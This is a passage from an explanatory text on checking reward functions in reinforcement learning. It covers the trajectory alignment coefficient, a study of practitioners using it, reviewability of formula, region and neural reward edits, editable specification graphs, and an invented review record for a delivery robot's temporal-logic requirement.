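σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function scores as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person considers equal. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

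In their driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking matches the reward function's on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

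The coefficient weights every pair equally. The one disagreement in this example makes the car accept a 10% risk of crashing when it could have stayed parked. A reward function that gave 11 for staying parked instead of 0 would also get 0.67, but its only error would be ranking staying parked above a safe trip, which would make the car useless rather than dangerous. A reviewer therefore needs to see which pairs disagree as well as the score.

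Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, a standard way to add intermediate rewards, provided the runs in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. This invariance is useful because these changes can speed up learning without altering which policy is best.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty agent from Booth and colleagues' study. When the practitioners saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

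The "expert", however, was the task's own performance measure, which also determined which choice counted as correct. The study therefore shows that the number helps people use a reliable ranking, but not how well the method works when a person's ranking contains mistakes or omits an important kind of run. The 12 runs came from agents trained on different reward functions so that the runs would vary. Coefficients based on these 12 runs correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

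Other tasks may need more data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of rewards for a racing game, the coefficient needed a large enough set of comparisons before it reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred. The main experiments collected only 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably helped little there. By contrast, a full ranking of 12 runs gives 66 pairs.

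*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the measure to tune and learn reward functions as well as check them. If a program tunes a reward function to score well on a set of comparisons, a reviewer needs new comparisons to check the result.

### What a reviewer can inspect

Refinement can change a formula, a region of the state space or a neural network, and a reviewer can examine each in different ways.

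| Edit | What a person can look at | What a program can answer | What stays hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed formula | The new text, and runs on which the versions disagree | Whether one version implies the other | Whether the named facts match the world |
| A convex hull that AutoSpec adds or removes | A map, if the region has two dimensions; otherwise slices or sample states | Whether a given state or a known object lies inside | Why those states matter, and what unrecorded objects are there |
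| A neural correction such as PBRR's | The correction for any chosen transition, and the largest corrections in a set of runs | How far the corrected reward agrees with new comparisons | How the network treats transitions that nobody has tested |

A reviewer can easily spot the flowerbed on a map of AutoSpec's waypoint, but would find it much harder to spot in a neural correction, because they would have to think of testing a run across the flowers. The formula's advantage is that a program can reason about it exhaustively. Siu and colleagues' experiments give little reason to think that people can do the same by reading it.

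### Edits with a recorded history

*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes keeping the requirements outside the policy, in a graph that people can read and edit. The agent consults this graph whenever it acts. The graph contains hard constraints, soft preferences and rules about when actions are possible, and it records where each edit came from.

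Their summary of the paper explains how an edit takes effect. In state s, the hard constraints C leave the agent only these actions:

A_G(s) = {a : C(s, a, G) = 0},

where G is the graph and C is 0 for a permitted action. Soft preferences reduce the reward to r(s, a) − λc(s, a, G), where c is the cost of going against a preference and λ is its weight. If the delivery robot's user added the constraint "no pickup while carrying a parcel", the robot would obey it from its next decision, without retraining.

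Blocking a bad action doesn't teach the robot a good one. If the second pickup is blocked, a policy that has learned to collect two parcels per trip might wait at the shelf and keep trying, because it never learned to leave with one. The position paper outlines how to evaluate such edits, but no experiment yet supports the proposal. Provenance shows only who changed a requirement and why, so a well-documented edit can still be wrong.

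### A review record for the delivery robot

The invented record below covers the change from the delivery draft to the intended formula. To limit the bias towards approving, the user labels each run before the program shows which version accepts it.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace G(pickup → F deliver) with G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) |
| Proposed by | The learning program, after the user rejected two runs that the draft accepts |
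| Evidence | The user said yes to {pickup}; {deliver}, and no to {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} and {pickup, deliver} |
| Behaviours gained | None; a program proved that the new formula implies the old one |
| Behaviours lost | 23 of the 43 three-step traces that the draft accepts. In 4, another pickup comes too early. In the other 19, the last pickup coincides with a delivery and no delivery follows |
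| Faults in both versions | Both accept an idle robot. The user rejects this, so the program proposes adding F pickup as a separate edit |
| Undecided | Both accept {pickup}; {pickup, deliver}; {deliver}, in which the robot collects a second parcel while delivering the first. The user isn't sure about this |
| Meaning of the facts | "Pickup": the gripper closes on a parcel. "Deliver": the parcel is on the office desk |
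| Retraining | On hold until the user has decided on F pickup |
| Approved by | The user, 5 October, from the labelled runs; an engineer, 6 October, from the formula and the proof |

The user confirmed that the program had correctly classified the runs she saw, and the engineer confirmed that the formula produces those classifications. If someone later changes what counts as "deliver", the user's answers will refer to the old meaning, and she will have to judge the runs again.
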